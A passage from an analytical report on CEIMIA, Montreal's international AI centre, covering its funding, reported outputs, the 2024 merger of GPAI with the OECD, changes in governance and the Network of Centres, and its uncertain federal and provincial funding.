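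The first step may be the most valuable, since a public body that decides it does not need an AI system avoids that system's environmental impact. Buyers do not have to adopt all 48 of the guide's practices at once. A matrix ranks the practices by how easy they are and how much harm they could prevent, so buyers can start with those that prevent the most harm for the least effort.

Quebec's government gave advice and feedback on the guide and took part in its expert advisory committee, according to IVADO. The government buys a lot of technology, so it could also use the guide itself. It is too early to expect results, because public purchasing is slow and the guide is only weeks old.

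### Who paid, and what the counts include

CEIMIA puts the total value of the projects it takes part in at just over C$12.1 million. About C$4 million of this is seed money and C$8.1 million is support for expanding projects. The total is not the centre's income, and some of it may not be cash, since CEIMIA's partners can contribute volunteers or other resources instead of money. The centre lists these main sources:

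| Source | Purpose | C$ million |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Data justice and data trusts | 3.6 |
| United Kingdom | Database for reaching net-zero emissions (apparently Weave) | 2.1 |
| Singapore | Privacy-enhancing technologies | 1.5 |
| Centres of excellence in four countries, including Canada | Joint projects | 0.58 |
| Philanthropic donors | Various projects | 0.48 |
| IDRC | Projects supporting low- and middle-income countries | 0.44 |
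| Not named | French-language discoverability | 0.2 |
| **Total listed** | | **8.9** |

The United Kingdom accounts for C$5.7 million, or nearly two-thirds of the listed funding. Its largest item funded work on data justice (how fairly data practices treat people) and data trusts (which manage data on other people's behalf).

The listed items add up to about C$3.2 million less than the C$12.1 million total. Most of the gap is probably seed money from CEIMIA's own budget, though the centre does not say so. The only change to the list since the 2023–24 report is an extra C$0.3 million for the British work on data justice and data trusts.

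The count of 87 outputs is two more than CEIMIA's yearly reporting supports. CEIMIA reported 50 outputs from 28 projects up to March 2024 and 35 the following year, which makes 85. What counts as an output matters more than this discrepancy. In the 2023–24 report, CEIMIA classed 34 of the 50 as applied and concrete, so about a third were something else. A year later, the director described 35 "practical tools", the same number as that year's total outputs. Either every output that year was a practical tool, or the centre had started to use the term more loosely.

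CEIMIA also says that more than 60 organisations have "tested or adopted" its results since 2021. An agency can test a checklist and then drop it or find serious faults in it, whereas adopting it means continuing to use it. On CEIMIA's account, Jigawa State, Türkiye and Uruguay tested the data roadmap, and all three could count towards the 60 whether or not they kept using it. The figure is a reasonable measure of CEIMIA's reach, but the number of organisations that adopted something could be anywhere from a handful to nearly all of them.

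## What changed for the centre when GPAI joined forces with the OECD?

On 1 July 2024, GPAI and the OECD merged their AI work into a single partnership under the GPAI name. Until then, CEIMIA had supported two of GPAI's expert groups. It now concentrates on applied projects, which it runs with the Paris and Tokyo centres under a separate brand. The OECD coordinates the policy work that carries GPAI's name. The centre has more freedom but less influence over what GPAI publishes, and its core funding has become harder to trace.

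### Why the two merged

GPAI had to decide on joining forces with the OECD because the agreement between Canada, France and the OECD on hosting its secretariat was due to expire in December 2023, and talks on a new one failed that year. Members extended the agreement to 30 June 2024, according to the concept note that GPAI (2024) approved four days before that deadline.

A working group that began with 18 members met five times between January and May 2024 and proposed two options. GPAI could keep its structure and move its secretariat out of the OECD, or it could keep its name and form a joint partnership with the OECD. The Executive Council chose the joint partnership in March.

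GPAI joined forces with the OECD partly to save money. According to the concept note, the change would end the cost of "two separate but overlapping Secretariats". Members had been contributing €54,000 each. Countries outside the OECD now pay €20,000 a year, and OECD members pay through the organisation's core budget.

The merger was hard to reconcile with ministers' 2023 promise to strengthen GPAI's "unique and independent identity". The New Delhi declaration that announced the merger even recalled that promise (GPAI, 2024). GPAI kept its name, but ministers had to confirm this in Belgrade in December 2024 "to remove any ongoing uncertainty" (GPAI, 2024).

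Independence mattered most to the countries outside the OECD. According to OECD (2024), the partnership began with 44 countries, 38 of which were OECD members. India, which then chaired GPAI, was not an OECD member. The concept note therefore gives every member an equal say and opens secretariat jobs to all their nationals. But this equality is limited because the partnership's budget is still part of the OECD's overall budget.

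### Overlap, visibility and use

GPAI's own documents point to three weaknesses in its first four years, mostly through the fixes they propose. The clearest is overlap with the OECD, which already had a network of AI experts with six groups. Two of these, one on data and privacy and the other on risk and accountability, were close to Montreal's themes.

Members merged the expert groups as well as the offices, which suggests that they saw some duplication in the work itself. If the overlap had been only administrative, they could have merged the offices and kept the expert groups separate. GPAI had a reasonable defence against the charge of duplication, because its job was to put principles into practice and the OECD network had no equivalent of its groups on the future of work or on commercialisation. The concept note also calls the two programmes complementary.

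Low visibility was a lesser complaint. In Belgrade, ministers thanked India for its efforts to make GPAI better known, including through online meetings. Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026, but their arrival is weak evidence of demand for the original partnership because they joined the merged one, at less than half the old fee. The co-chairs' statement from that month's Council meeting, GPAI (2026), cites growing interest from other countries.

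The third problem was getting governments to use what the experts produced. Members asked for a new structure whose operations would "serve the Members" and make it easier to work with experts. The concept note gave the heads of the expert groups a place in the main meetings. In 2026 the co-chairs replied that GPAI had built "important bridges between research and AI policy development", but they named no law or policy that had come from an expert report. CEIMIA has a better answer in its Innovation Workshop, where officials help choose the problems before the experts start work.

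All of this evidence comes from GPAI's members, who had reasons to be polite about their own creation and to justify changing it. It supports the argument about overlap fairly well. It also shows that governments wanted closer contact with the experts, but not how many reports went unread.

### Who decides now

| | Before July 2024 | Since July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| CEIMIA's main work | Supporting the groups on responsible AI and data governance | GPAI Associated Projects |
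| Who writes GPAI reports | Experts, with a centre's support | The OECD secretariat, with experts |
| Who approves the reports | The experts leading the project | The Plenary, where every member has a seat |
| Who clears the centre's projects | The Executive Council, through an annual work plan | Nobody formally, but members get three weeks to comment |
| CEIMIA's formal place | Support office for the experts | A Steering Group seat and observer status in the Plenary |
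| CEIMIA's funding | Home governments and project sponsors | The same |

The OECD secretariat now drafts the reports that carry the GPAI name. It prepares an outline with the relevant experts and takes it to the Steering Group and then the Plenary for comment. It then writes the full text, which the Plenary must approve by consensus. CEIMIA used to hire the researchers and manage the funding for these reports, and it can still comment on them.

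An Associated Project has a much simpler procedure. The experts or centre behind it inform the members through the secretariat, and members have three weeks to comment on the proposal and its use of the affiliated brand. The concept note provides for no vote at this stage. But the project gets no money from the partnership, and its results must look different from official GPAI work. A centre needs the Plenary's approval to put the GPAI name on a result, and one government can block a consensus.

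The centre can try things that some governments might not endorse, if it finds the money. Its seat on the Steering Group also lets it propose agenda items and projects. But that group only prepares decisions for the Plenary to make, and CEIMIA can speak in the Plenary but not vote.

The February 2026 Council meeting gives some idea of how much influence the centres have lost. Ministers discussed six priorities, including AI agents, policy tracking, data on computing capacity and the reporting framework for a G7 code of conduct. The co-chairs' statement presents these as part of the secretariat's work. It covers the three centres in one paragraph, where ministers welcome an update on pilots, challenges and activities for young people. This makes the centres look like a side programme, although a ministerial summary naturally favours policy, and one of the six priorities, agriculture, had been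 a theme at the centres' 2024 workshop.

### The Network of Centres and its workshops

The three centres, CEIMIA, Inria and NICT, responded by signing a memorandum of understanding after the Paris workshop in May 2024, and they now work together as the Network of Centres. CEIMIA's *Network of Centres for International Cooperation in AI* lists Aurélie Simard and Yuko Harayama as the heads of the Paris and Tokyo centres.

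The network's cycle starts with a workshop and continues through a laboratory, an incubator and an academy. CEIMIA's roadmap for sharing government data roughly follows this order, from research (the laboratory) to pilots with governments (the incubator) and workshops for GPAI members (the academy). A project can stop at any stage if no government or sponsor wants to take it further.

CEIMIA designed the Innovation Workshop that starts the cycle. It held the first workshop, on generative AI and the environment, in Montreal, and the other two centres then adopted the format.

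| Workshop | Participants | Countries | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal | About 110 | 18 (governments only) | 19 |
| Paris, May 2024 | About 120 | 24 | About 30 |
| Tokyo, May 2025 | 140, or more than 170 | 36, or 40 | 52 |

Reported attendance in Tokyo varies. CEIMIA's 2024–25 activity report gives 140 participants from 36 countries. The OECD's *The Network of Centres of the GPAI Expert Community's Innovation Workshop* gives more than 170 participants, as does Séguin (2025) in *CEIMIA in Action*, a post on the centre's own site that gives the number of countries as 40. The higher figures might include organisers or people who joined online, but none of the three sources explains its count. Attendance grew by either figure. The 52 experts in Tokyo came from both the GPAI and OECD communities, so the merger had widened the pool of experts.

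The number of ideas that become projects matters more. In Paris, participants spent 12 hours in working sessions and produced ten project ideas with implementation plans. In Tokyo, 12 groups worked on four themes: AI in the Global South, compatibility between countries' AI rules, multilingual AI and open-source AI. Two new projects followed in 2026. That is a modest number for 12 groups, although a workshop should filter out some ideas.

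### The 2026 work plan

According to OECD, the centres are supporting nine Associated Projects in 2026, but its page of highlights names only seven:

| Project | What it does | Montreal's part |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling Responsible AI Solutions | Mentors teams that build AI systems | Managed earlier rounds |
| Government Data Sharing Roadmap | Helps public bodies share data | Managed its development |
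| VIADUCT | Tackles barriers to sharing data for AI training | Not specified |
| AI@Work Labs Network | Connects laboratories that study AI and employment | Not specified |
| Student communities | Gives students practical work and international contacts | Runs SimuvAction, one of three activities |
| Multilingual and multicultural AI | Develops datasets and models that reflect more languages and cultures | Joint launch by the centres |
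| Living labs for impact | Collects and tests good practice on an open platform | Joint launch by the centres |

The missing two may not be highlights, or the nine may count the student project's three activities separately, since six other projects plus three would make nine.

SimuvAction is the only item the OECD assigns to CEIMIA by name. Montreal probably also leads the mentoring programme and the data roadmap, given its record on both. The student project and the AI@Work network are closer to Paris's old theme, the future of work. Montreal probably leads two of the seven items and has a share in at least three others.

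The plan has a practical advantage over the old expert groups, because most of the projects offer something a government or company can join or test. The OECD also expects the results to inform GPAI's policy discussions, but it gives no example of a GPAI policy that changed because of them. Without that link, the centres' work could be useful to participants without affecting the partnership.

### Who pays for the centre now?

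The main federal agreement ended on 30 September 2025. Canada Economic Development for Quebec Regions' *Grants and Contributions* lists a contribution of C$8,818,000 to Montréal International, starting on 9 July 2020, for the operating costs of a new international AI organisation in Montreal. The entry does not name CEIMIA, but the recipient, purpose and date fit. The contribution accounts for most of the federal pledge of up to C$10 million.

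The agency amended the agreement in March 2025, perhaps to extend it, since a five-year term would have ended that July. The money averages about C$1.7 million a year over the whole period. Quebec's C$5 million would add C$1 million a year if the centre spent it evenly over five years.

There is no documented renewal from either government. The OECD still describes the three centres as having national funding and support. CEIMIA was still operating in June 2026, eight months after the federal agreement ended, so it had some source of funding, but neither fact shows that it received a new grant.

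Quebec's records do not show whether the province funds CEIMIA. In *Consolider l'écosystème québécois de l'intelligence artificielle*, a release on money for IVADO, the Government of Quebec says it supports CEIMIA's work within GPAI. The release also mentions C$125 million for AI measures in Quebec's 2022–2027 innovation strategy, but that general budget is not evidence of a grant to the centre. The international relations ministry made 17 commitments of C$25,000 or more in June 2026, none to CEIMIA, according to the Ministère des Relations internationales et de la Francophonie's *Liste des engagements financiers de 25 000 $ et plus* (2026). The list covers only one month at one ministry, so it does little to rule out provincial funding.

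CEIMIA's 2024–25 activity report is more useful for understanding the centre's expectations than its finances. The accounts chapter reports a clean opinion from the auditor, Raymond Chabot Grant Thornton, but doesn't give revenue, spending or reserves. The outlook for 2025–26 focuses on "resilience". CEIMIA described the year as pivotal and planned to strengthen the Network of Centres and diversify its sources of revenue. Management evidently did not want to depend on the founding grants, which was sensible because the centre's main federal agreement was about to end.

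Replacing core funding with project money is difficult. The United Kingdom and Singapore paid for particular pieces of work, and such sponsors have little reason to cover salaries between projects or the cost of attending GPAI meetings. CEIMIA's smaller supporters included Google.org, which backed a webinar in September 2025 on making AI systems work together. The centre may now be relying on a mix of projects, reserves and public support that it has not announced, but only its full accounts could confirm this.

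### A smaller part of Ottawa's plans

Canada can also pursue its AI diplomacy through the G7, the G20, the Council of Europe and the AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in 2023, all of which GPAI's ministers listed in New Delhi. GPAI has grown to 46 countries and the European Union, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, but its own Council met in February 2026 on the margins of one of those summits.

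This competition does not necessarily hurt CEIMIA, because the centre can work for other forums. In July 2025, it and the Canadian government organised a virtual G7 workshop on how smaller companies could apply the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of G7 principles for AI developers. CEIMIA has also advised the United Nations' high-level body on AI through the body's expert network.

Ottawa's priorities are a bigger concern. The Government of Canada's *Stratégie nationale d'intelligence artificielle du Canada* (2026) mentions GPAI in its chapter on international partnerships, but only as an example of Canada's past leadership. The chapter's main project is an alliance for technological sovereignty that Canada and Germany launched in February 2026, covering shared computing infrastructure, access to capital and joint research. The chapter also refers to 11 recent international partnerships that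 involve AI. Many of these aim to promote investment and exports and to reduce dependence on the dominant technology companies. CEIMIA does not specialise in these areas.

The same chapter praises the ALL IN conference as a national platform for Canadian AI, but CEIMIA's role in it may have shrunk. Scale AI designed and coordinated the 2025 programme, according to Séguin.

One measure in the strategy does suit the centre's work. Canada wants to lead an international effort on open-source AI, involving governments, researchers, companies and civil society, and to build a shared library of tools. CEIMIA's work is to bring such groups together, and open-source AI was one of the four themes in Tokyo. On the day the strategy came out, CEIMIA (2026) presented itself as a "neutral broker" and offered to help Ottawa carry out the strategy. Its statement mentioned no new role or money.
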